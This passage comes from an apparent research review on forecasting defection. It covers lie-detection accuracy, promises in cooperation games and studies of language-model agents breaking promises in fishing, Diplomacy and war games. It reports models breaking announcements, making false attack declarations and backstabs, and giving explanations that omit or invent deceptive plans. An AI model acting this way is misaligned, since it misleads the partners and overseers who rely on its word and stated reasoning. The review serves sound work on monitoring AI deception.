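A program can do better by using many weak cues at once. Researchers train it on statements that they know, or assume, to be true or false. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports on such programs and pooled the results of 3,653 programs. The average accuracy was 74%, after adjusting for unequal numbers of lies and truths.

That is much higher than the 54% that people achieve, but the programs had been trained on labelled examples, often hundreds, of exactly the sort of statement they had to judge. The people in Bond and DePaulo's experiments had no such training. People who use structured checklists to score the content of a statement reach about 70%.

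Some of the 74% score may also have little to do with detecting lies. Of the 289 reports, 120 were about fake reviews, and 74 reports used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews in these collections came from Tripadvisor, while researchers paid online workers to write the fake ones. A program could therefore score well by learning how Tripadvisor's users differ from paid workers. Such a program might classify a trader who had stayed at the hotel but lied about the breakfast as honest.

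In other cases, the labels may be wrong. Only 36 reports used statements that the researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of an object in front of the speaker. In 110 others, the researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and largely had to trust them to comply. People who invent a story often borrow from real experiences, so a "false" account of a holiday may be mostly true. Loconte and colleagues also estimate that, after allowing for other differences between studies, accuracy was 62% in experiments done in person and 80% in those done online, possibly because online studies provide more examples to learn from.

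More advanced methods have brought little improvement. The most accurate were fine-tuned text classifiers, which are existing language models that researchers trained further on labelled lies and truths, but they beat simple statistical methods by only 3.5 percentage points. Large language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, were about one point less accurate than the simple methods. Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in March 2025, so their results don't cover models released since then.

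### What happens on unfamiliar topics

A monitor for negotiations would have to judge conversations unlike those in its training data, but researchers tested only 24% of the programs in the review on a separate collection of statements. Accuracy was almost 5 points lower on average in these tests, though many of them stayed close to the original subject. When the subject changes, accuracy can fall to chance. Loconte and colleagues describe a program that learned to recognise false opinions but failed on false statements about people's intentions.

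That example is worrying for anyone who wants to forecast defection, because a promise is a statement about an intention. A program trained on fake reviews or false opinions would probably not help judge whether a supplier intends to deliver in March.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) suggests that a lack of suitable training data does not fully explain the problem. Its dataset, DEFABEL, counts an argument as deceptive if the writer believes the claim is false, whether or not it actually is. Several types of program that had done well on other datasets performed close to chance on this one. When people mixed their lies with accurate facts, the usual linguistic cues had no significant connection with deception.

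The large language models in these tests called most of the texts truthful. Their explanations suggest that this was because they treated correct facts and expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty. When the researchers asked them to reason step by step, the models called too many texts deceptive instead. Checking facts can catch some lies, but it can't reveal whether a negotiator means to keep a promise, because a promise made in February to ship on 3 March is not yet correct or incorrect.

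### Language models as judges

Language models may have picked up a bias towards belief from people. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models. The people were right 50% to 53% of the time and believed 59% to 64% of the statements, much as in older experiments. The models believed between 67% and 99%, depending on the model and the question. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not mention possible deception unless the researchers asked about it. A company that wants a language model to check for lies therefore has to tell it to, and how it does so may affect the answer.

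A larger set of experiments found the opposite bias in some settings. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged recordings of people. They gave the model various personas, or invented identities, to adopt as a judge, and varied the length and type of the recording, the background information and the share of lies. Higley reports that the personas added up to more than 19,000 AI "participants".

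The model was most accurate, at 58%, on statements about how people felt about their friends, and it classified 72% of those statements as truthful. But when it judged interviews with people suspected of cheating, it classified more than three quarters of them as cheats who were lying. In one of the studies, it correctly identified 86% of the lies but only 20% of the truths.

With equal numbers of lies and truths, those two rates average 53%, which looks like ordinary human performance. With one lie in ten, the same judge would be right only 26% of the time, because it would wrongly accuse most of the honest people. Markowitz and Levine found a similar drop when they used a realistic share of lies. The model was right 16% of the time on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time.

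These figures are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could do, because gemini-1.5-flash was a small, inexpensive model even in 2024. The change in bias is more useful. Accusatory questions, or a setting in which lies seem likely, may make a model more likely to judge any speaker a liar. A monitor told to watch for treachery could easily make the same mistake, and testing it on equal numbers of honest and dishonest negotiators would hide the problem.

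### How this fits with Diplomacy

Diplomacy players caught 20% of lies, compared with 47% for people in the laboratory. But they were also much more trusting and flagged only about 7% of all messages, so the lower catch rate doesn't by itself show that they were worse at telling lies from truth. Bond and DePaulo account for differences in trust by dividing the odds that a judge believes a true message by the odds that the judge believes a lie. A judge who can't tell the difference scores 1, however trusting they are. The laboratory average was 1.46.

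In the two Diplomacy test games, players believed about 2,144 true messages and doubted 124, and they believed 165 lies and doubted 42:

(2,144 / 124) / (165 / 42) ≈ 4.4

By this measure the players were considerably better than laboratory judges. Two games are too few to put much weight on the exact number, but a gap in this direction makes sense because the players knew the board, remembered what each ally had done before and could ask somebody else. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people who described how they had discovered a lie rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Usually they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from other people. Most laboratory experiments remove these sources of information to isolate behaviour and language.

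A long relationship should in principle also make language more informative. Suppose a cue in a single message separates liars from truth tellers by 0.26 standard deviations, enough for 55% accuracy. If a program averaged the cue over 25 messages, and the random variation in each message were independent, the separation would grow fivefold to 1.3 standard deviations and accuracy would rise to 74%.

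Real messages are not independent, though. Someone who writes curtly will do so in all 25, so averaging them only confirms that the writer is curt. Comparing a writer's messages with their own earlier ones would remove the effect of that habit, and it might help, since people detect lies slightly better when they have heard the speaker before. But people's style also changes when they are busy, tired or losing. Niculae and colleagues' program analyzed whole seasons of messages and was still right only 57% of the time.

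Their result therefore conflicts less with the laboratory results than it seems to. A cue can be real and still be nearly useless to a listener, because statistical significance depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the difference. With 250 betrayers and 250 loyal allies, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations would have a p-value of about 0.004, which would convince most researchers, but someone who used the same cue to judge one ally would be wrong 45% of the time. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, by Levine, makes the same point about the 54% figure. With so many judges, its difference from 50% is highly statistically significant, but 54% is still poor accuracy in practice.

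Experiments on false intentions come closest to the forecasting problem. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* mentions only two earlier studies in which people judged whether others meant to do what they said. In one, two observers recognised about three quarters of both the liars and the truth tellers. In the other, people who read interview transcripts were right about 70% of the time. In one of the article's own experiments, observers did worse than chance. These results are too few and too inconsistent to show whether false promises are easier to detect than false accounts of the past.

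Most laboratory studies also leave out the decision to deceive, because researchers usually make every participant lie at some point, including people who would much rather not. In a negotiation, people choose whether to lie, and their character and what they stand to gain affect that choice. Bond and DePaulo suggest that where deception is common, people may judge honesty more by incentives than by behaviour. For example, Germany might have learned more by working out what Austria could gain from an invasion than by rereading Austria's friendly letter.

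## Experiments in which people talk and then choose whether to cooperate

Economists and psychologists have also studied promises in simple games where everyone can see what each player stands to gain. Two people talk, each secretly chooses whether to cooperate, and the researchers compare the choices with the conversation. This is closer to forecasting a defection than most lie-detection experiments, because the players talk before they choose and the researchers record each choice.

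### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of these experiments use a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the payoffs from an influential 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $2, partner gets $2 | You get $0, partner gets $3 |
| You defect | You get $3, partner gets $0 | You get $1, partner gets $1 |

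A player earns a dollar more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get $1 each instead of the $2 each they would get by cooperating. A player who plans to defect also does better if the partner cooperates, so they have a reason to sound cooperative beforehand.

Game theorists call the selfish choice "defecting" even when the player has promised nothing. Some of the defections in these experiments broke no agreement, so a program that predicts them isn't necessarily predicting broken promises.

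### Whether players can predict their partners' choices

Frank, Gilovich and Regan put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. The participants knew that they would then play the game with each of the other two people in their group, and they had to predict what each would do. *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) reports that the 198 predictions were right 11 percentage points more often than chance.

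Belot and colleagues object to that definition of chance. Suppose that 75 of 100 players cooperate, and that their partners also predict cooperation 75 times but pick those players at random. The partners would be right 62.5% of the time:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Adding 11 points gives 73.5%, which is below the 75% that someone would get right by predicting cooperation every time. Belot and colleagues conclude that the participants in 1993 did no better than they would have by always predicting cooperation.

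They are right about accuracy, but the predictions could still be useful. In the hypothetical example, partners who were right 73.5% of the time would predict 25 defections and be right about 12 of them, which is nearly half, although only a quarter of all players defect. The Matthews correlation would be 0.29, compared with 0 for always predicting cooperation.

The result has also held up fairly well. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined them with the original and two by other researchers, for a total of about 700 participants. They measured success much as Bond and DePaulo did for lies. They divided the odds that a player predicts a cooperator will cooperate by the odds that a player predicts a defector will cooperate, so a ratio of 1 again means guessing.

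Their own three experiments scored 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00. The one that scored 0.90 failed to replicate the effect. It had some of the largest conversation groups, which may have given people less chance to get to know each other. The combined score for all six experiments was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. On the same kind of measure, laboratory judges of lies scored 1.46 and Diplomacy players about 4.4. If half the players cooperated and their partners recognised cooperators and defectors equally well, a score of 2.19 would mean about 60% accuracy.

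The combined figure leaves out players who openly said they would defect. In every known case, their partners believed them and were right. The figure covers only players who promised to cooperate or did not say what they would do, and their choices are harder to predict.

In theory, would-be defectors could catch up with the people trying to detect them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an evolutionary arms race between the ability to read other people's intentions and the ability to manipulate them, in which either could gain an advantage. Skill at manipulation becomes more valuable to a defector as the gains from successful cheating grow.

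These results don't show which cues revealed people's intentions, because the participants met in person and could use faces and voices as well as words. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions seem to be less accurate when players don't know during the conversation that a game will follow. They suggest that such conversations are less informative in general. Another possibility is that partners need promises to predict accurately, and people can't make promises about a game they haven't heard of.

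### Promises on a Dutch game show

A Dutch television show that Belot and colleagues studied provides a good test of that idea. The last two contestants each made a short speech and then secretly chose to share the prize or grab it. If both shared, they split the money. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The median prize was €1,683.

This differs slightly from the standard prisoner's dilemma. Grabbing never pays less than sharing, but if the partner grabs, both choices pay nothing. A contestant who expects to be cheated can therefore share, or grab in revenge, without losing money.

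The researchers had 69 episodes with 138 players, 43% of whom shared. They showed a few episodes to each of 169 observers, mostly students. The observers estimated each player's chance of sharing before and after the speeches, and earned more for accurate estimates. The table compares what players said with what they did, and with the observers' average estimate after the speeches.

| What the player said | Players | Share who shared the prize | Observers' average estimate |
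|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to share without being asked | 45 | 73% | 55% |
| Promised to share when the host asked | 19 | 26% | 52% |
| Made no explicit promise | 74 | 28% | 50% |

(The published table gives the sizes of the two promise groups the other way round, but only 45 voluntary and 19 prompted promises fit the overall sharing rate.)

A voluntary promise was a strong cue that a player would share. A rule based only on this cue, predicting that players who volunteered a promise would share and the rest would grab, would have been correct for 100 of the 138 players (72%). Always predicting a grab would have been correct for 57%. The rule's Matthews correlation would be 0.43, about three times that of Niculae and colleagues' program for predicting which friendships would end in betrayal. This comparison favors the rule, because the rule was derived from the same players used to score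 it and everyone on the show knew exactly when the decision would come.

Players who made a voluntary promise were over 40 percentage points more likely to share, but hearing one raised the observers' estimates of the chance of sharing by only about 5 points. On average, those estimates were 7 points higher for players who shared than for those who grabbed, a statistically significant but small difference. If every estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of sharing, the observers were right 52% of the time, less often than someone who always predicted a grab.

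Promises prompted by the host did not predict sharing. Almost every player whom the host asked for a promise gave one, and these players then shared about as often as those who had promised nothing. The host's question seems to have drawn out promises without changing how people acted. Anyone who responds to a vague offer by insisting on a clear promise may therefore get one, but lose the chance to learn from whether the other side would have volunteered it.

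Belot and colleagues report that observers could tell true promises from false ones, at least when the host had prompted the promise. They call this the Columbo effect, after the television detective who surprises suspects with one last question. The evidence is thin because only about five players kept a prompted promise. Observers happened to distrust these players at first, giving them a 43% chance of sharing. After the speeches they raised this to 53%, almost the same as the 52% they gave players who broke a prompted promise. Observers in this study tended to move away from extreme first estimates whatever the players said, which may explain some of the rise. The researchers say the effect remains after allowing for this.

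In about 33 episodes one player shared and the other grabbed, and in about 23 both grabbed. So at most about 33 of the 79 grabs, fewer than half, betrayed a partner who was still cooperating.

### Explicit promises and evasive ones

The British show *Golden Balls* ended with the same game, except that contestants chose to "split" or "steal" an average prize of over £13,000. They first talked for about 20 seconds. In more than 83% of the conversations, somebody stated an intention to split, yet nearly half of the contestants stole. Merely mentioning an intention to cooperate is therefore a weak cue.

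*Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) classifies these statements from 284 episodes by whether the contestant stated the intention outright and whether they attached a condition. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Without a condition | With a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I will split." | "I will split if you do." |
| Implicit | "I didn't come here to be greedy." | "If we trust each other, we'll both go home happy." |

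The classification is based on the idea that many people dislike lying even when they are willing to take the money. Before stealing, such a person might prefer to say that trust would make both players happy rather than "I will split", because they can still insist afterwards that the statement was true.

The results fit this idea, since contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to split. Turmunkh and colleagues conclude that how much room a statement leaves for reinterpretation is a good guide to its credibility. Some evasive speakers may not have been planning to steal, though. A contestant who says "I will split if you do" may mean it, then look at the other player's face and lose confidence. For forecasting, the wording is a warning sign either way, but it would be unfair to treat a conditional promise as evidence of dishonesty.

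### Promises in writing

A monitor that reads messages can't see faces or hear voices, so experiments with written promises are a closer match. In *Promises and lies*, Chen and Houser (2016) had people write messages by hand in a three-person version of the trust game. In an ordinary trust game, one player decides whether to give money to another, who then decides whether to give some back. Observers judged how trustworthy the messages were and predicted what the writers would do. The researchers used these judgments to classify each message as a promise or empty talk.

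Observers put more trust in promises and in longer messages. Length may be a poor reason to trust someone, because contestants on *Golden Balls* who said more than the median number of words were 10% more likely to steal.

*Promises and Lies* (Chen and Houser, 2013), an earlier version of the study, found that readers were more likely to trust promises that mentioned money, even though the people who wrote them were less likely to keep their word. A program trained to imitate human judgments would learn the same mistake, but one trained on the outcomes could learn to distrust such promises. The cue may be specific to this game. Almost every promise in a business negotiation mentions money, so a mention of money would not help predict which promises will be broken.

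### An algorithm that predicts who will steal

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) tested whether a program could combine such cues to predict choices on *Golden Balls*. The study used 430 contestants, 46% of whom stole. For each contestant, the program received age, gender, the size of the prize, and measurements of facial expression and voice. It also received the number of words the contestant spoke, how positive they were, whether they included an explicit promise, and whether they included an implicit one. The researchers trained the program on 302 contestants and tested it on the other 128.

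The program correctly predicted the choices of 65.6% of the test contestants, while 615 people who each watched 20 of the conversations were right 53.5% of the time. Always predicting "split" would have been right about 54% of the time, although Serra-Garcia and Gneezy call the viewers' accuracy slightly better than chance. The viewers did not improve when the researchers told them after each video what the contestant had done.

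A second measure, which the base rate does not affect, is the probability that a randomly chosen stealer receives a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen splitter. Guessing scores 0.5. The program scored 0.71 and the people scored 0.53. Another group of people watched with the sound off and scored 0.49, so anything the first group picked up came from what contestants said or how they sounded.

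In the test, the program missed about 19 stealers and wrongly flagged about 25 splitters. If 46% of the test contestants stole, as in the full sample, about 62% of its flags were correct, it caught about 68% of the stealers, and its Matthews correlation was roughly 0.31. With only 128 contestants, the true accuracy could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. A monitor that had only the text would also lack the faces, voices and perhaps ages, which were among the program's more useful features.

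### When a warning helps

An accurate program is of little use if people ignore it, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy ran a second experiment with 597 people, who all watched the same 20 videos. Some saw warnings on four of the videos, two saying that the contestant was very likely to steal and two that the contestant was very likely to split. Three of the four warnings were correct, but the researchers did not tell participants how reliable the program was. One group saw each warning before the video, and another saw it afterwards, just before giving an estimate.

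| | No warning | Warning before the video | Warning after the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to split" videos | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to steal" videos | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct predictions, "likely to split" videos | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct predictions, "likely to steal" videos | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |

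Warnings about stealing raised accuracy by 20 points when people saw them first, but by only 6 points when people saw them afterwards, a gain that could have been due to chance. Both groups thought the program was about equally accurate, so lower trust in it does not explain the difference. Participants' explanations suggest that those who saw the warnings later had already made up their minds. Only 35% of them said they relied on the warnings at least partly, compared with 71% of those who saw the warnings first.

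A late warning had little effect on the viewers in this experiment, even though they had known the contestant for less than a minute and had no money in the deal. This is a problem for a monitor that watches a long negotiation, because by the time it has read enough messages to raise an alarm, the person it is meant to protect has usually formed an opinion of the other side. A manager who has spent three weeks working towards an agreement might be harder to persuade than the viewers were, although nobody in these experiments was in that position.

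The program was also better at recognising cooperators. Across all the test videos for which it made a confident prediction, 79% of its split predictions and 64% of its steal predictions were correct. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that people show more signs of intending to split than of intending to steal. An explicit promise is one sign that a player intends to split, but a player could have many reasons for not making one.

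### Whether commitments predict better than tone

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy measured both promises and positive wording in the same *Golden Balls* conversations, so the two can be compared directly. Contestants who made explicit, unconditional promises were 43% less likely to steal. This was the largest difference among the 22 characteristics they compared, ahead of age. Contestants whose words were more positive than the median were 33% more likely to steal, which fits Niculae and colleagues' finding that betrayers in Diplomacy games were more cheerful.

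Cheerfulness looks like a weaker cue after accounting for the other characteristics, such as the contestant's age and the size of the prize, because positive words then raised the program's predicted risk of stealing only slightly. Contestants who looked sadder or spoke more quietly were more likely to steal in the simple comparison, but the program's predictions linked both to splitting. Because these two cues reverse when other characteristics are added, they are a poor basis for a monitor.

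When people play games like these, their commitments appear to predict cooperation better than their tone does. In theory, such promises should carry no information, because they aren't binding and don't change the payoffs. They are informative only because some people who intend to defect are reluctant to say outright that they won't. The contestants were also on television, where friends and colleagues could watch them break their word.

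Diplomacy players may feel less of this reluctance, since lying is an accepted part of the game. That could be why words such as "sincerely" were associated with lies in Peskov and colleagues' games. But the findings don't necessarily conflict, because those words describe the speaker, while "I will split" commits the speaker to an action.

The commitment cue also fails when a player promises to share and then defects, which is when a victim most needs a warning. On the Dutch show, about 12 of the 45 players who volunteered a promise grabbed the money anyway, and a monitor that relied on promises would have predicted that they would all share. Observers could hardly tell these players from the ones who kept their promises, giving the first group a 53% chance of sharing and the second 56%.

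Most business deals would put a monitor in that position, because a supplier has to promise something to get a deal. How firmly the supplier promises might still be useful. "We will deliver 400 units on 3 March" leaves less room for reinterpretation than "we expect to be able to deliver in early March, if demand allows". But an honest supplier with an unreliable factory would also choose the second wording, and none of these games included a player who wanted to keep a promise but could not.

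## How often AI agents break their word in games

On the television game shows, a firm promise was a good sign that a contestant would cooperate, apparently because some people are reluctant to lie outright. AI agents may not share that reluctance. In several experiments, they went back on between a third and two thirds of what they had announced or researchers had announced for them. An agent can also change course after promising, as Germany did over Sweden, so a monitor's chances of predicting defection depend on why agents break promises as well as how often.

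### Announcements that the researchers assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, into six games with three to five players. In one game, each player catches up to five fish from a shared lake, but if the total exceeds three times the number of players, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The prompt contained the public announcements of the model and the other players, an instruction to maximise the model's own payout, and a request for its actual choice with a brief explanation. The game had no penalty for breaking an announcement.

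On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models did not write these announcements, though. Shi and colleagues assigned them, working through the possible combinations so that every model faced the same choices. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. This is plausible but untested. A model that chose its own announcement might announce what it already planned to do, and so break its word less often.

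The model had no part in choosing the wording of an announcement, so a monitor could not have used that wording to forecast what the model would do. The monitor would have had to rely on the rules of the game instead.

In some of the games, the rules alone could explain how often models broke their word. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. With three players, each token contributed returns only half a token to the contributor, so a player who cares only about their own payout contributes nothing, whatever anyone has announced. The assigned announcements were spread evenly from zero to five tokens, so a model that always contributed nothing would contradict its announcement in five cases out of six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all broke their word at that rate at every group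 size, which suggests that the announcement made no difference to them. Qwen3-30B had a rate of 0%.

Many of the broken announcements also harmed nobody. In one fishing case, the model announces that it will catch two fish, and two other players announce four each. The total of ten would destroy the lake, which can survive a catch of at most nine. If the model catches only one fish, it breaks its word but saves the lake and still gets a fish. Shi and colleagues classify each broken announcement by its effects, assuming that the other players keep theirs. The breakdown below averages their published rates across models and group sizes.

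| Effect of breaking the announcement | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 29% |
| The model gains and the group is worse off | 16% |
| The model does not gain but the group does | 3% |
| Neither gains | 9% |

The 16% in the second row is the closest to what a negotiating partner would want to be warned about, and it is much less alarming than the headline figure.

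### What the models wrote about breaking their word

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements and rate how far each one acknowledged the break. About half (49.6%) did not mention the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any change. About 30% described the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". The remaining 16% used words like "lie" or "break promise", or included strategic reasoning, such as that nobody could observe the choice.

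Only four of the nine models studied by Shi and colleagues usually broke promises without acknowledging it in their explanations, although the paper concludes that most of the models did. Across all models combined, most explanations did not acknowledge the break. The share that did not was 89% for GPT-5-nano and 85% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Qwen3-235B.

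The lack of any mention of the contradiction in a model's reasoning is also weak evidence that the model was unaware of it. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so a model could have considered the contradiction and left it out, and some companies filter the reasoning that their models show to users.

An explanation that openly describes a deception can mislead too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", before taking five fish. But the researchers had made that announcement, so the model can't have made it to encourage others. The model appears to have invented the deceptive plan afterwards to explain a choice it had just made. Shi and colleagues present this explanation as an example of the highest level of awareness, but anyone who took it at face value would wrongly conclude that the model had planned the deception.

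### Promises in Diplomacy games between AI agents

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, in which the models write their own promises. The researchers tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. The tested model always played France, mainly against small models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and when it found several candidates it kept only the one it was most confident about. A second copy then checked the next set of orders to see whether France had kept the promise.

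The share of promises that models broke ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, and depended heavily on what the model had promised.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10% | 25% | 30% | 23% |
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 19% | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| A joint attack | 60% | 62% | 62% | 78% |
| Support for the other player's unit | 66% | 74% | 72% | 76% |

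Duffy and colleagues call these "betrayal rates". They suggest that the models had some understanding of the strategic consequences of their promises, since the models kept easy promises and broke the ones that would limit their freedom most.

The models' trouble with writing correct orders could produce the same pattern. France can keep a promise not to interfere by leaving its units where they are, but to keep a promise of support it has to write an order that names the right units and provinces. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and Duffy and colleagues note that the models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. With the basic prompt, Mistral-Small told its units to stay put 59% of the time. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that did nothing all game would keep its promises of non-interference and break every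 promise of support.

The judges add further uncertainty. Duffy and colleagues compared three runs of GPT-4o on 50 messages and found 84% agreement, which is only moderate after allowing for chance. Since all three runs used the same model, they could also all make the same mistake.

### Bluffs, diversions and backstabs

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 copies of GPT-5-mini build up industry and armies, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared biosphere for up to 40 turns. Each agent could declare whom it would attack on the next turn, or that it would attack nobody. When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of these declarations were false. When the prompt permitted lying, the figure rose to 65%.

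False declarations took three forms.

| Form | Declaration | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | "I will attack A" | Attacked nobody |
| Diversion | "I will attack A" | Attacked B |
| Backstab | "I will attack nobody" | Attacked A |

Backstabs made up about 0.4% to 2% of all declarations. Permission to lie hardly changed this rate, but diversions doubled, from 17% to 34%, and bluffs rose by less. A bluff is unpleasant for the agent that prepares for an attack, but nearly the opposite of a betrayal.

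The low figure for backstabs understates the risk of trusting a promise of peace. That risk is the share of such promises that end in an attack, which depends on how often agents promised peace. If 20% of declarations promised peace and 2% of all declarations were backstabs, one promise of peace in ten would be false. A diversion can also surprise its victim, since B had some reason to feel safe after hearing the agent name A.

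Bhandary and colleagues count every false declaration as a lie, but some of the 44% could be changes of plan. An agent made its declaration on one turn and acted on the next, by which time its neighbours might have grown stronger or attacked it. The effect of permission is better evidence of deception. Allowing agents to lie raised the rate by 21 percentage points with the game otherwise unchanged, so at least some false declarations depended on whether lying seemed acceptable, and not only on events in the game.

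### An agent that keeps changing its plan

Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta built in 2022, shows how an agent can break promises without planning to. It reached the top 10% of players with more than one game in an online league. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it connects its words to its moves:

1. A planning module predicts what each player will do and chooses a move for Cicero.
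2. A language model writes a message to fit that move and the move that Cicero hopes its partner will make.
3. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would be strategically harmful.
4. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message.
5. At the end of the turn, it plays the latest plan.

Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and tells Italy that it will support an attack on Bulgaria. Russia then offers Austria something better, and Cicero recalculates and sends its army elsewhere. The records show a broken promise to Italy, but Cicero wrote its message exactly as it would have if Russia had made no offer, so even a perfect reader could not have predicted the break from that message. Cicero's design does not require it to tell Italy about the new plan, and its filters may block a message that would reveal an attack.

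Promises about later turns are even less reliable. Bakhtin and colleagues took the moves for those promises from a model that imitates human players, not from Cicero's planning module. A message about next year therefore reflects what a person might plan in Cicero's position, and Cicero may have no plan for that year.

Some of Cicero's messages did not match even its current plan. Experts rated messages from 126 situations, before the filters had removed any, and judged 93% of them consistent with what Cicero was about to do. The other 7% were mistakes by the language model, but they would have misled a partner as much as a lie.

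Members of the Meta team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind but "does not intentionally lie". One of them, Andrew Goff, added that it only "lied" by accident, since the team could see that it meant its messages when it sent them. The LessWrong essay *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that Cicero more likely exploited a loosely written rule against backstabbing while keeping its "strategic flexibility". They disagree about whether such an agent should be called honest, but a monitor faces the same difficulty either way, because the agent's plan can change after it sends a message.

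In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised, people suspected that 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people (7.1%). Yet the program that looks for broken commitments flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of the messages people sent each other. That program makes so many errors that its exact rates mean little. They also can't be compared with the rates of 35% to 51% in Duffy and colleagues' games, because those are percentages of promises, while these are percentages of all messages, and most Diplomacy messages contain no promise.

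### Three kinds of broken promise

These examples suggest dividing broken promises by what the agent would have done if it had been forced to act when it made the promise. This avoids deciding whether a program can "mean" what it writes.

| Kind | If forced to act at once, the agent would have | Possible signs in its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Planned deception | Broken the promise | In the promise itself and in later messages |
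| Change of plan | Kept the promise | Only in messages written after the change, or in signs of pressure to change |
| Incoherence | Kept it or broken it, depending on chance or error | Contradictions, impossible promises and earlier mistakes |

Planned deception is the only kind of broken promise in which the decision to defect could affect the promise's wording. Even then, a sign is possible but far from certain. People who deceive may be tense or overcompensate, but an AI agent may have nothing comparable and could write exactly what a loyal partner would write.

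To detect that an agent has changed its plan, a monitor has to read the messages the agent writes afterward. If Cicero has promised to support an attack on Bulgaria and then drops that support from its plan, its later messages follow the new plan, so it may stop mentioning Bulgaria or propose something incompatible with the promise. A program that compared successive messages about the same move could detect this. But Cicero also recalculates its plan after its last message, and no message reflects a change made at that point. The monitor could still estimate whether a change is likely from what the agent stands to gain, as an experienced player would, but the offer that causes the change often arrives in a private conversation with another player.

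Incoherence can also be hard to forecast because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Shi and colleagues gave each model the same prompt five times and recorded its most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93% of cases, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22%. When an agent's choice varies this much between identical prompts, its choice can't be predicted with certainty from the earlier messages, so a forecast can at best give a probability. In one case, Qwen3-30B explained that catching more fish "would violate my promise" and concluded that zero was the best choice, but the recorded catch was five. Either the model contradicted itself within a few sentences, or the explanation and the recorded choice came from different runs.

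Incoherent agents may still be detectably unreliable. If France promises to support an attack on a province that none of its units can reach, a program that knows the rules can tell at once that the promise will fail. The warning would be useful even though France isn't planning a betrayal.

The proportions of broken promises that come from planned deception, changes of plan and incoherence are unknown. Shi and colleagues' experiment contains no planned deception, because the models did not choose what to announce, so its 56.6% figure doesn't measure how often an AI agent makes a promise it already intends to break. Duffy and colleagues' figures could include all three kinds, and incoherence is probably common among the broken promises of support. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, the effect of permission suggests some planned deception, but the researchers compared only declarations and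 actions, so they can't distinguish planned deception from changes of plan.

This affects how to judge a monitor that relies on language cues. Suppose half of all broken promises are planned and the monitor catches 60% of those. Suppose it also raises an alarm for 10% of the promises that the agent was on course to keep when it made them, whether or not it later changed its plan. Its recall for broken promises as a whole would be:

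0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

A test on all broken promises would show that it caught 35% of them, although it was fairly good at the only part of the task where the wording of a promise could help. The overall rate is still the one that matters to a partner who loses an army because of a broken promise.

Researchers could measure the three kinds directly by pausing a game right after a promise and asking the agent for its orders several times. If the agent broke the promise almost every time, it had already planned the deception. If it reliably kept the promise then but broke it later in the real game, its plan had changed. If its answers were mixed, it had no settled plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues did something similar with people, who had to enter their intended moves before each round of talks. Duffy and colleagues' software can already replay a single phase 120 times for less than $10,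 though they used it to test prompts and persuasion, not promises.

### Whether talking makes agents steadier

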